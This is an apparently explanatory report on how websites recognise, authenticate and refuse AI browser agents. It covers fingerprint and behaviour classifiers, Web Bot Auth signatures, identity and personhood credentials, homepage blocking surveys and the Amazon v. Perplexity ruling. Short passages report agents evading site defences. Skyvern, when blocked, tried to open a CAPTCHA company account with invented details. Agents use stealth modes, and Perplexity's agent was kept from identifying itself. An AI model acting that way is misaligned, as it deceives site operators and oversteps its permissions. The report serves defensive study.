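A valid CAPTCHA token is evidence that someone or something solved a puzzle, or paid up to half a cent for the solution. A high trust score is evidence that the session resembles those of established users, but it doesn't measure intent. The score filters out some agents, but in the example of the shop with 10,000 visits, agents make up 10% of visitors before the check and about 7% of those admitted.

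A block rate measured with one set-up may not hold for another. Five of the nine set-ups that Rilla and colleagues tested ran different models in the same agent software, and reCAPTCHA v3 caught them in 0% to 30% of runs. It caught two commercial cloud agents every time. If platforms block a developer's agent whenever it runs on the developer's own servers, the developer cannot assume that they would also block the same model on a customer's computer.

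## Recognising agents by fingerprint and behaviour

A trust score reduces a visit to a single number. Several research teams have tested what a site could learn if it collected the underlying evidence. They record visits by people and by known agents, train a classifier on most of the recordings, and check whether it can identify the visitor in the rest.

### Three layers of evidence

Before any page loads, the site sees the visitor's IP address and which company runs that part of the network. It also receives the opening message of the encrypted connection, in which the visitor's software lists the encryption methods it supports. Chrome, Firefox and a simple scraper send different lists, whatever name they give in the User-Agent header. Sites often store the list as a short code called JA4. Fayolle and colleagues recorded 21 of these codes, and ChatGPT Agent had one that no other tool in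 their tests shared. Agents that drove an ordinary copy of Chrome mostly had the same codes as people using Chrome.

Once the page loads, the site can also collect traits of the browser and the machine. Some cloud agents run on near-identical machines, so these traits hardly change between visits. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported 13 processor cores. An agent on a user's own laptop mostly reports that laptop's traits.

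Behavioural data takes the longest to collect because the visitor has to do something first. A script on the page records when each key goes down and up, how the page scrolls and where the pointer moves. A scraper that does not run JavaScript leaves no such record, but the absence is a strong hint of automation, since nearly every person's browser runs scripts.

### Six agents on nine defended sites

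Fayolle and colleagues built ten versions of a simple website with a clock and a form. One had no defences. Seven had one defence each: robots.txt, a name filter, reCAPTCHA v3, a CAPTCHA called Prosopo, Anubis, Cloudflare's Turnstile or Cloudflare's free bot filter. The last two combined several defences. One used free open-source tools and the other relied on Cloudflare's products.

Between 28 January and 24 February 2026, the researchers started 1,449 visits, some by hand and the rest with 12 tools: three simple scrapers, three browser-scripting programs and six AI agents. Most agents had to get in and post a short message through the form. Crawl4AI, which mainly reads pages, only had to report a code shown on the page.

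Two agents passed all nine defences with at least one model. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, passed them with both models tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, passed them with Sonnet 4.5, but with Opus 4.5 it failed Prosopo and the combination that included Prosopo. The other four agents each failed at least one defence in every configuration. The open-source combination kept out three of the six agents. The Cloudflare combination kept out only ChatGPT Agent in every configuration.

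The defence did not cause all of these failures. Claude for Chrome refused to solve the Prosopo puzzle in 20 attempts, and the researchers recorded the refusals as blocked visits. A safety case that credited them to both the CAPTCHA and the model's training would count one protection twice. Blocked agents also did not always stop. Skyvern sometimes responded to Prosopo by going to the CAPTCHA company's website and trying to open an account with invented details.

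The researchers then tested whether a classifier could recognise the tools from their traces. They excluded the simple scrapers, which left 1,370 recorded visits. They trained the classifier on four-fifths of these visits and tested it on the rest, and repeated this ten times with different random splits.

| Evidence used | Visits assigned to the right tool |
|---|---|
| IP address and network | 59.6% |
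| Opening message of the connection | 45.4% |
| Both of these | 80.6% |
| Browser traits | 93.1% |
| All of the above | 99.3% |

The classifier could separate the cloud agents using network evidence alone. The local agents shared computers and connections with each other and with the human visitors, so the classifier needed browser traits to tell them apart.

Crawl4AI and Browser Use, another of the six agents, also offer stealth settings meant to help them avoid detection. Both agents passed reCAPTCHA v3 with these settings off and failed it with them on. The settings can give a browser a combination of traits that ordinary browsers rarely have. The reputation service also flagged as abusive 98% of the addresses that Browser Use's stealth mode sent traffic from, compared with 2% for its normal cloud mode. Stealth settings did help Crawl4AI get past Cloudflare's free bot filter, which it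 failed in its standard mode and passed in both of its stealth modes.

### Why a recognisable agent still gets in

An agent can pass every defence and still be easy to recognise, because most of the nine defences test for something narrower than whether the visitor is an agent. Prosopo checks whether the visitor completed the challenge, Anubis checks a calculation, and the name filter compares a name with a list. An agent can pass all three while its browser reports traits that no human visitor's browser has.

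The classifier also had an easier job than a commercial service. It had labelled examples of the tools it had to recognise, and it only had to choose among them and the human visitors. A commercial service meets agents it has never seen, on millions of devices, and loses its customers money if it turns away people with unusual browsers. The human data in this study came from only 40 visits, which the researchers made on two Linux laptops. The 99.3% therefore shows that these agents left distinctive traces, but a shop could not expect the same accuracy.

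Newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests, which probably matters more for the first finding than for the second. A more capable model may solve puzzles that its predecessor could not. The connection and browser traits come mainly from the agent's software and the machine it runs on, and the choice of model made no significant difference to the JA4 codes. But new versions of the software can change those traits, and several tools changed noticeably during the four months of the study.

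### Typing, scrolling and mouse movement

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) used behaviour to recognise agents, which Fayolle and colleagues did not do. It covered seven agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent made 1,000 visits to a test website, where it booked a flight, shopped or posted in a forum. The human data came from 546 recordings of 56 students doing the same tasks.

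The agents' pointers jumped straight to the place they clicked, while the students' pointers travelled across the page. Some agents filled a text box all at once. Those that typed left average gaps of under ten milliseconds between keys, far shorter and more regular than the students'. The agents also scrolled in jumps, although ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer on average than the students.

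The researchers measured their classifier with the F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of a visitor's sessions and is usually right when it names that visitor. With browser traits alone, the average F1 was 0.82 out of 1. The classifier often confused Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome because they had produced identical browser fingerprints on the same Mac. With behaviour alone the score was 0.999, and with both it made no mistakes.

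These scores fell when the classifier was tested on a task left out of its training. With behaviour alone, F1 dropped to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. With browser traits added, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. But the local agents ran on the researchers' computers and the students used their own, so part of that stability may come from the classifier recognising the computers.

The classifier's accuracy also levelled off only after about one minute when it used both fingerprints and behaviour, and after about three minutes when it used behaviour alone. Most agents finished their task within three minutes.

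Wang and colleagues also turned on the two settings for AI bots in Cloudflare's free plan and had all seven agents repeat the tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus. Manus is on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so the block probably depended on Manus identifying itself, which is voluntary. Cloudflare blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but the agents on the users' computers still finished the tasks.

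A small site using Cloudflare's free settings would have let six of the seven agents finish. The seven-to-one result is not a fair comparison of the two systems, though, because the researchers had trained their classifier on these seven agents and did not test Cloudflare's paid products.

All these results concern agents as their makers supply them. Wang and colleagues expect detection to become harder if future agents imitate people more closely.

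### Naming the agent or the model

A platform that wants to admit one company's agent and refuse another's has to know which agent is visiting. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran six agents, some with newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, through seven test pages 30 times each. They compared these visits with those of 30 people and three conventional crawlers.

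The classifier correctly identified every agent and every person from their behaviour. It did much worse with network evidence, because the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had almost identical connections and request headers. Using either connections or headers alone, it correctly identified none of the visits by Google's agent.

Two features of the experiment probably made the task easier. All 30 people used the researchers' own laptop, so a classifier could learn to recognise that machine instead of people in general. Four of the six agents also skipped the last page in all 30 runs. The behavioural data included which pages a visitor had opened, so the classifier could have used this quirk, which might not appear on another website.

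Accuracy was also much lower early in a visit. After three requests, the average F1 using all the evidence was just over 0.6. The researchers did not test whether a classifier trained on one version of an agent would recognise the next version.

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to identify the language model inside an agent, using a classifier that received only the agent's actions and their timing. They gave 14 models the same 1,050 tasks, either answering questions with Wikipedia or choosing products on Amazon. Every model used the same harness, the software that shows a model the page and carries out its clicks. The classifier did not have to distinguish agents from human visitors.

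The study's headline figure of 96% is the F1 score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one of the four sets of tasks. Averages across all models were lower and fell sharply when conditions changed.

| Where the researchers tested the classifier | Average F1 | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Same set of tasks as in training | 73–79% | about 7% |
| Other set of tasks on the same website | 41–56% | about 7% |
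| The other website | 26–30% | about 7% |
| Same tasks with a different harness (six models) | 10–21% | about 17% |

The classifier had learned how a model behaves in one harness on one site. Training it on recordings from both harnesses brought the average back to between 74% and 81%, and retraining took seconds. A platform could keep such a classifier up to date, but only if it had labelled recordings of each new model and harness.

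The classifier was less reliable at flagging models it had not been trained on. When the researchers left one model out of training, the classifier usually did better than chance at detecting that the model's visits were unfamiliar, but often only slightly. It did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks for Seed-2.0-Lite, the model it identified most easily when trained on it. The researchers did not find that more capable models were harder to recognise, as a model's accuracy on one set of questions was not significantly related to how well the classifier identified it.

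Recognition can also help an attacker. Lugoloobi and colleagues present their result mainly as a security risk, because the owner of a malicious site could identify a visiting model and then choose an attack known to work against it.

### False alarms when agents are rare

Accuracy on a test set with thousands of agent visits does not tell a site how often its alarms will be right. That also depends on how common agents are among its visitors. Let *a* be the share of visits that come from agents, *d* the share of agents that the detector catches and *f* the share of people it wrongly flags. If every other visitor is a person, the share of alarms that are correct is

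*a* × *d* / (*a* × *d* + (1 − *a*) × *f*).

Suppose a detector catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people, and a shop receives 100,000 visits. If 5% of the visits come from agents, the detector flags 4,500 of the 5,000 agents and 950 of the 95,000 people, so about 83% of its alarms are correct. If only 0.1% come from agents, it flags 90 of the 100 agents and 999 of the 99,900 people, so about 8% of its alarms are correct. If the shop refused every flagged visitor in this second case, it would turn away about 11 people for each agent.

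Catching more agents would hardly help in the second case, because even a detector that caught all 100 would be right in only about 9% of its alarms. To reach 83% again, the shop would need a detector that wrongly flags only about one person in 5,300.

Nobody knows what share of traffic comes from agents on most sites. Wang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare figure that AI bots made 8.7% of webpage requests in 2025. Multiplying this by the 1.7% of AI-driven traffic that HUMAN Security attributed to browser agents gives an estimate of 0.15%. This is rough because the two companies see different traffic and define their categories differently. Agent traffic has also grown very quickly since, so the share could now be several times higher, and it will differ from site to site.

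Fayolle and colleagues also left their test sites open for about three months without running any experiments on them. None of the uninvited visitors clearly matched any of their six agents. Agents had little reason to visit these sites, which had random names and no advertising.

The studies also included too few people to show how often their detectors would raise false alarms. If a detector makes no mistakes on *n* independent human visits, its true false-alarm rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) tested classifiers on 600 visits, and all the errors were confusions between scripted bots and AI agents. But only 24 of the visits were human, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 12%. The study by Kang and colleagues included 30 people, so its rate could be as high as about 10%. Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on roughly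 110 human recordings, which lowers the limit to about 3%, or somewhat more because several recordings came from the same student. Confirming a rate of one in 5,300 would take about 16,000 human visits without an error.

A shop can still use a detector whose alarms are mostly wrong if it responds to them with a second check instead of a refusal.

### Recognising an agent does not reveal its purpose

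The researchers labelled each visit with the tool or model that made it, so all these classifiers learned to recognise agents rather than harm. Wang and colleagues describe their aim as detecting agents "regardless of intent". An agent that buys one pair of shoes and an agent that opens twenty accounts to collect the new-customer discount may use the same software on the same kind of machine. Their fingerprints would then match, and their typing and scrolling might too.

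This adds a second base-rate problem. Suppose agents make up 5% of the shop's 100,000 visits and one agent visit in fifty is harmful. If the detector catches harmful agents as often as harmless ones, harmful agents trigger about 90 of its 5,450 alarms, or less than 2%. The rest are triggered by people and by harmless agents, many of which were sent by paying customers.

A site that wants no agents at all, such as an online exam, only has to recognise an agent to refuse it. A shop that welcomes agents has to look at what they do in its accounts, such as how many discounts they claim or whose orders they try to open.

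Fingerprints can still help after an incident. If a platform can identify the responsible agent, it can tell the developer, who may be able to correct the model or cut off the customer. Identifying the product is more realistic than identifying the model inside it, since the model classifier did little better than guessing when the harness was new to it. If a private individual runs a developer's model in a harness the platform has never recorded, the platform may not know which developer to contact.

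## Agents that sign their requests

A site that relies on fingerprints has to guess which company's agent is visiting. An operator can remove much of the guesswork by attaching a digital signature to each request its agent sends as proof of identity. A signature is far harder to fake than a User-Agent name.

To make a digital signature, the operator first creates two matching keys, both long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if even one character of the signed text has changed. Working out the private key from the public key would take impractically long.

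A password shared between the agent and the site would also prove identity, but the operator would have to arrange one with every site its agent might visit. With a public key, a site can check an agent on its first visit.

### Web Bot Auth step by step

Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard for signing web requests in this way. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out its September 2026 version. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

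The operator first publishes its public keys in a file called the key directory, at a fixed place on a web domain it controls. The directory can hold several keys, so the operator can add a new key before removing an old one.

When the agent requests a page from our shop, its software chooses which parts of the request to sign. It must sign the shop's domain name or the page's full address, and it can also sign the type of request, such as reading a page or submitting a form, and a short code computed from the contents. The signature also covers the time of signing and an expiry time. The draft recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute (Rijo, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, 2026).

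The agent then sends the request with three extra headers. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
GET /shoes/blue-42
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: agent-company.example
Signature-Input: covers Host and Signature-Agent;
                 created 12:00:00; expires 12:01:00; key K7
Signature: d41f7a...
```

The Signature-Agent header gives the location of the key directory. Signature-Input lists the signed parts of the request, the signature's creation and expiry times, and an identifier for the key. The Signature header contains the signature.

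The shop fetches the directory from agent-company.example, finds key K7 and uses it to check the signature. It also checks that the signature has not expired. A security company such as Cloudflare can do these checks for the shop, and either can keep a copy of the directory instead of fetching it for every request. Whoever checks the signature must confirm that K7 came from the domain named in the request. Otherwise an impostor could sign with its own key and put another company's domain in the header.

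Sometimes the site can't complete the signature check, for example because the operator's server is down. Meunier and Major recommend that the site then put the request through its ordinary bot checks instead of treating the signature as valid or forged.

### A standard still in draft

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, approved a working group for Web Bot Auth in October 2025. The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page lists three milestones. By the end of April 2026, the group was due to send the IETF's steering group one specification for authenticating bots and another for conveying information about them. Operational guidance was due by the end of August.

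The group missed all three dates. In early September the page listed no document beside any of the milestones. The group adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September, four months after the finished specification was due. The draft expires on 5 March 2027.

Companies have started using signatures before the standard is finished. Cloudflare added them to its programme for verified bots in July 2025, and some agents still send the Signature-Agent header in a format that a later draft replaced.

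### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a private key signed the covered parts of the request, and that the matching public key appears at the named address. If the shop knows which company owns agent-company.example, and the company has kept its private key safe, the shop can attribute the request to that company. It can then rate-limit the company's agent, block it or report a problem, even if the agent's IP address keeps changing.

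The signature does not prove that the user authorised the request. An agent that logs in with a stolen password signs its requests in the same way as one that logs in for the real customer. Meunier and Major also state that a signature does not show whether the agent is benign.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a "card" that an operator can publish to state its agent's purpose, contact details and expected request rate. The operator writes the card and can leave most of it blank. A site can check that the card came from the operator, but not that the agent will behave as described.

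A signature also doesn't identify the model, because an operator can switch models and keep the same key. *Proof-of-Agentness* points out that a scripted program can use an authenticated agent identity too, so there may be no language model involved. A site therefore can't learn anything about a model's safety training from the signature.

### Stolen keys and copied signatures

A thief who obtains an operator's private key can sign requests as that operator. Meunier and Major's draft defines only one way to revoke the key, which is for the operator to remove it from its directory. Each site goes on accepting the key until it refreshes its copy of the directory. In the draft's example, sites may keep a copy for a day, so some may accept a stolen key for up to a day after the operator removes it.

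Copying a signature does less damage than stealing the key. A signature made for our shop works only on that site and only until it expires. But if it covers only the shop's domain name, as in the example above, it is valid for any page or form on the site. An operator can prevent this by signing more of the request, although the draft does not require it.

### One operator, many users

Many operators sign on behalf of all their users. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents" that take instructions from the public while the company hosting them signs the requests. If one user has such an agent open twenty accounts at an online shop to collect the new-customer discount, the shop sees the same signer as it does for thousands of ordinary purchases. Blocking the company would block all its users. A company-wide rate limit would do little to stop the abuse, because a limit loose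 enough for 10,000 users hardly restricts any one of them.

The key may not even show which business is running the agent. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which other companies run agents, signs browser traffic with its own key, and Rijo reports that keys for individual customers are only planned.

Akamai, which also sells bot protection, argues that sites need to tell apart the users behind a shared agent so they can block only the one causing trouble. Cloudflare introduced a tool for this in November 2026, called a "Hashed User ID". It lets a site act against one account at an agent company without shutting out the others (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). The site presumably depends on the agent company to supply the ID, since only that company knows who is giving the instructions.

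The shop then also depends on the agent company's sign-up checks. If a banned user can open another account with the agent company using a new email address, the shop will see a new ID and may admit the same person again.

### A harmful agent need not sign

Signing is voluntary, as Wang and colleagues stress, so someone who wants to cause harm can leave the signature out. The request then looks like one from an ordinary browser, which is also unsigned. Meunier and Major write that their protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised" and that a missing signature is not evidence of anything.

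Some honest agents also have trouble signing. If an operator put its private key into software that runs on users' own computers, any user could extract the key and sign whatever they liked. An open-source agent such as OpenClaw may have no company operating each copy. Its users could publish their own keys, but each user would need a web domain.

If the shop blocks a signed agent for opening too many accounts, the agent's operator can remove the signature and try again, or register a new domain and sign under that. The operator therefore loses only the advantage that the shop gives accepted signed agents over everyone else. If the shop treats both alike, the operator loses almost nothing.

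Signatures matter only if the shop treats unsigned visitors worse, for example with lower rate limits or an extra check before payment. But nearly all its human customers are unsigned too, so the shop has to tell unsigned agents from humans. For that it must again rely on fingerprints, with the false alarms they produce.

Signing does make that search more productive. In the earlier example of a shop with 5,000 agent visits, harmful agents triggered only 90 of the detector's 5,450 alarms, or less than 2%. If 4,000 of the harmless agents sign and the shop lets them skip the detector, it raises only 1,850 alarms, and the same 90 make up almost 5% of them. The shop catches no more harmful agents, but it bothers far fewer good customers. This assumes that every harmful agent stays unsigned, and the shop would still have to watch signed agents. Akamai warns that scalpers could exploit the trust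 a site places in an authenticated agent.

If a developer operates its own agent and signs every request, platforms can reliably recognise, limit and report that agent. The developer could cite this in a safety case for the hosted product, together with evidence of how platforms respond. The same evidence would not cover unsigned agents that other people run on the developer's model.

### What it costs small operators and anonymous users

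Anyone can create a key for free and register a domain cheaply, so a valid signature from an unknown domain gives a site little reason to trust the sender. Sites will probably rely on lists of approved operators. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that Cloudflare controls such a list. An operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic, so a student with a small archiving bot could sign every request correctly and still fail to qualify. Cloudflare also removes operators whose traffic dries up. The post accepts that these rules work as quality control for Cloudflare's customers, but also calls them gatekeeping.

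The working group knew of this risk from the start. An early *DRAFT Charter* said that the design should not create new "choke points" around the identity of software other than browsers. The approved charter asks the group to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks", which sounds weaker. It also says that the operational guidance will address effects on the web's openness, but that guidance is not due until August 2026.

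Signing also reduces privacy. A person who runs an agent under a personal domain shows the same identity to a newspaper, a clinic and a political forum, and those sites could combine their records. For this reason, Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to an individual. A user of a large company's agent is harder to single out, but the company can log everything the agent does.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way to vouch for agents without naming them. The agent's operator first registers with an "anchor", an organisation that checks a condition, such as that the operator is a real company or has paid $100, and then issues an endorsement. When the agent visits a site, it proves that it holds an endorsement from that anchor and has not already used it on that site in the current period. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical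 method that reveals nothing beyond the statement being proved. The site, or a service working for it, then gives the agent a credential that allows a limited number of requests.

From the credential alone, the site can learn which anchor approved the agent, but not which agent it is or whether it has visited before. The site can still limit the agent's requests, but it cannot block a particular operator or review one agent's past behaviour. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that this would make patterns of misuse such as credential stuffing harder to detect, and that cheap registration would let one bot collect several credentials. They describe their proposal as work in progress without significant security analysis.

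Twenty credentials at $100 each would cost $2,000, far more than the $200 value of twenty discounts at our shop. But the operator could use the same credentials at other shops, and would recover the money at the tenth shop.

### Other things to vouch for

Web Bot Auth does not identify the user or specify what the user has authorised the agent to do. Several other proposals cover these points or add information about the agent itself.

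*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. The company running the system would attach information to the identifier, such as the system's safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. An investigator could then trace harm to one instance instead of to a product with millions of users. The information is only as reliable as the company that supplies it or the body that certified it. A harmful operator also has the same reason to omit the identifier as to omit a signature.

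*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents show what their users have permitted. It extends OAuth, a standard people already use to give one app limited access to their account with another. One token identifies the user, another identifies the agent, and a delegation token links the two and specifies what the agent may do.

This would help with an agent that exceeds its instructions. If the delegation token allows the agent to buy one pair of shoes for up to $100, the shop can refuse when the agent tries to open a second account, even though nobody intended harm. It would not help against a user who wants the twenty accounts and authorises them. A hijacked agent could also do damage within the limits its user set.

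*Towards an Agent-First Web (2026)* proposes a simpler version, in which a header carries a delegation token that links the agent to the user's existing account. A newspaper could recognise a subscriber's agent without learning the subscriber's name.

Payment networks vouch for agents to merchants. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol builds on the same signature standard as Web Bot Auth. According to Akamai, Visa authenticates the agent, and a token shows the merchant who the customer is and how the customer will pay. Akamai also describes KYAPay, from the payments company Skyfire, which registers agents and gives each one a token that identifies whom it acts for. These schemes suit shops best, because a code repository trying to stop an agent from uploading a malicious file has no payment to check.

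Personhood credentials verify people rather than agents. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that an issuer, such as a government, gives to each person only once. The holder can prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. The site can recognise the holder when they return, but different sites cannot match their records of the holder, even with the issuer's help.

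Such a credential limits how many different people one person can pass as. If our shop accepts credentials from two issuers and allows one discount per credential, a person can claim at most two discounts instead of twenty, however many agents they run. The credential cannot show who or what is using it, since its holder can lend it, sell it or give it to an agent. It would also do little against harm that requires only one account. Adler and colleagues warn that people without a credential could lose access to services and that issuers could gain too much power.

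| Scheme | Who vouches | For what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | The operator | Its key signed the request | Any site |
| Anonymous Bot Authentication | An anchor | The unnamed agent's operator met the anchor's conditions | Sites that accept the anchor |
| Agent identifiers | The company running the agent | Which instance is acting, and facts about it | Sites, users and investigators |
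| Authenticated delegation | The user, through an identity provider | What the agent may do for that user | The service the agent visits |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | The agent's identity, with the customer's identity and payment details | Merchants |
| Personhood credentials | An issuer such as a government | The holder is a person and has only one credential from that issuer | Sites that accept the issuer |

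None of these parties vouches that the model will behave safely. The closest thing to such an assurance is an agent identifier that includes a safety certification, but someone would first have to carry out a meaningful evaluation.

### Adoption and standards work in 2026

Few agents signed their requests at the start of the year. *The 2025 AI Agent Index (2026)* surveyed 30 prominent agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven published stable names and IP address ranges that sites could check, while six used names like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses.

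Other large operators have since begun to sign some of their traffic. Google published guidance for its Google-Agent in May, but called signing experimental and advised sites to keep using address checks by default. Around 12 October, Meta began signing some requests from one of its crawlers and from Muse, an assistant that browses and shops from cloud servers. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) attributes this finding to Jérôme Segura of the bot-detection company DataDome, who saw only a "relatively small number" of signed requests and gave no count. Segura concluded that sites still need fingerprinting. DataDome sells fingerprinting, but his conclusion follows from the low number of signed requests.

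More companies are ready to check signatures. Cloudflare checks them across its network, and Shopify and the hosting company Vercel have added support. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which is built on the same foundation as Visa's protocol, handled the first card payment by an agent in the Netherlands.

Standards work on users and their permissions is at an earlier stage. The IETF group's charter excludes authenticating the person behind an agent. In November, Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take that problem to standards bodies, though Rijo notes that the announcement did not name the coalition's members. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The same month, its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how organisations could apply existing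 identity standards to software and AI agents.

A separate project, PACT (Private Access Control Tokens), is meant to verify both people and agents. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) reports that Google, Shopify and browser makers backed Cloudflare's work on it in June. Rescorla and Barnes build on a design that grew out of PACT. If browsers gave people such tokens automatically, a site could treat visitors without any credential more strictly and turn away fewer human customers. It might still turn away people with older or unusual browsers.

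In the meantime, sites will receive agents that carry no evidence of who operates them or what the user has permitted. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, recommends checking the operator's signature and the user's permission where an agent provides them. For agents that look like the customer, it recommends limits the service puts on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo the result.

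## Which sites are defended, and in whose interest

A site can check signatures, scores or fingerprints only if its owner has installed a tool to do so. Two surveys from 2026 suggest that most popular sites turn away few automated visitors, at least from their homepages.

### Two surveys of homepages

In June 2026 DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten test bots to the homepages of 21,491 heavily visited sites in 15 industries. Rijo (2026) reports in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* that 65.3% of the sites let all ten in without a block or a challenge. Only 2.4% stopped all ten, and the remaining third or so stopped some. DataDome benefits commercially if sites look poorly protected. Stopping all ten is also a strict standard, since a site that stops nine fails it.

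Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), of the University of Bamberg, measured blocking for a different reason. They wanted to know how many sites researchers miss when they use automated browsers to study privacy and security on the web. In late February and early March 2026, they loaded the homepages of the 10,000 most popular sites from data-centre addresses, using four browser set-ups. Sites blocked headless Chromium, which runs without a visible window, in 15.2% of cases, Chromium with a window in 7.2%, and Firefox in 6.8%, with or without a window.

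Most of that difference came from sites checking what the browser declared about itself, which is how about three-quarters of the sites that blocked only headless Chromium detected it. The figure of about 7% is therefore probably the better guide for an AI agent that drives an ordinary browser window, although the researchers' browsers connected from data centres and many agents do not.

About 35% of DataDome's sites stopped at least one bot, while blocks were much rarer in the Bamberg survey. Differences in method may explain the gap. DataDome tested each site with ten different bots, while the Bamberg survey used four browser set-ups, so DataDome's sites had more chances to block at least one. The surveys also used different lists of sites and different definitions of a block. DataDome counted any challenge, while Gundelach and colleagues, in the Bamberg survey, counted only three error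 codes. They therefore recorded a site as open if it sent a puzzle or a stripped-down page with the code for success.

Neither survey measured how many sites are protected at login or payment, where it matters most. A shop wants strangers to see its homepage, so it may check them only when they log in or pay. Gundelach and colleagues found that 46% of the sites they could scan ran code looking for at least one sign that is useful only for detecting automation. That is about three times the share that blocked headless Chromium, so many sites apparently look for bots without turning them away at the homepage. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Nearly two-thirds of tested websites fail every bot test* that AI traffic to the login pages of DataDome's customers grew more than eightfold in the first half of 2026.

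Coverage also depends heavily on the company that delivers a site's pages. About 37% of sites on Cloudflare's network blocked at least one of the four browser set-ups, compared with 26.4% on Akamai's and 5.1% on Google's. The sites' popularity did not explain the difference. A safety argument that assumed well-known sites were well defended would therefore be wrong about many of them.

### The refusals of autumn 2026

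A site that can stop agents still has to decide which ones to stop. In October 2026 The Verge described several companies turning agents away, in an article that Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes at length. Yelp said that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets for their users, and JPMorgan Chase and the broker Charles Schwab were keeping agents out of customers' accounts. Users also reported new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak, although a user whose agent fails an ordinary bot check can mistake it for a ban.

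Delta itself said that it had no system for bookings through outside agents, but did not confirm that it was deliberately blocking any, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони* (2026).

The financial companies cited security. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said it was unsafe that some agents transfer money by logging in with a password the customer has shared and reading the screen. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, argued that neither the customer nor the broker can fully control a chatbot that holds the account password. Schwab was blocking dozens of attempts a week, but not yet hundreds, according to InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження* (2026).

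These companies object less to agents that only view information. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that big banks commonly let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own. Schwab plans to let customers connect outside language models through an interface it controls, where the models would be able to view balances but not make transfers. Schwab is also building its own assistant, Charley, so it has a commercial reason as well as a security reason to keep customers inside its service.

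Meta, whose Muse assistant ran into several of these blocks, replied that businesses that turn away a personal agent are also turning away the customer using it. Neely (2026), in *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, suggests that some refusals may be opening positions in a negotiation, and calls Yelp's policy "a price list, not a principle". Meta has already signed up Walmart, Gap, Sephora and Best Buy as partners for Muse, and Shopify has opened its network of shops to agents.

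### Amazon, Perplexity and Muse

Amazon has gone furthest in trying to keep agents out, in court and on its own site. Its lawsuit concerns Comet, Perplexity's browser, which runs on the user's computer and has an optional agent. According to the federal appeals ruling in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Ninth Circuit, 2026), the agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon's shop. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that the agent was not allowed on its site. Amazon could have blocked the agent if it had identified itself, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

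Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, reports that Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a rival product that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling. In March 2026 a judge ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out until the case was decided. The appeals court suspended the order while it considered the matter, then cancelled the order on 4 August.

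The appeal depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity had, because Perplexity's servers direct the agent's steps. Perplexity compared the agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at the checkout. The judges found that neither side's precedents closely matched the case. They concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law.

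The court also considered what harm Amazon would suffer if the agent kept shopping. Amazon said the agent might not pick the best price, delivery method or product, but the court found this harm too abstract. The evidence of security risks was also limited. Only one risk in the declaration by Amazon's expert involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's. The court held that a ban would "impair consumer choice" and so would not serve the public interest.

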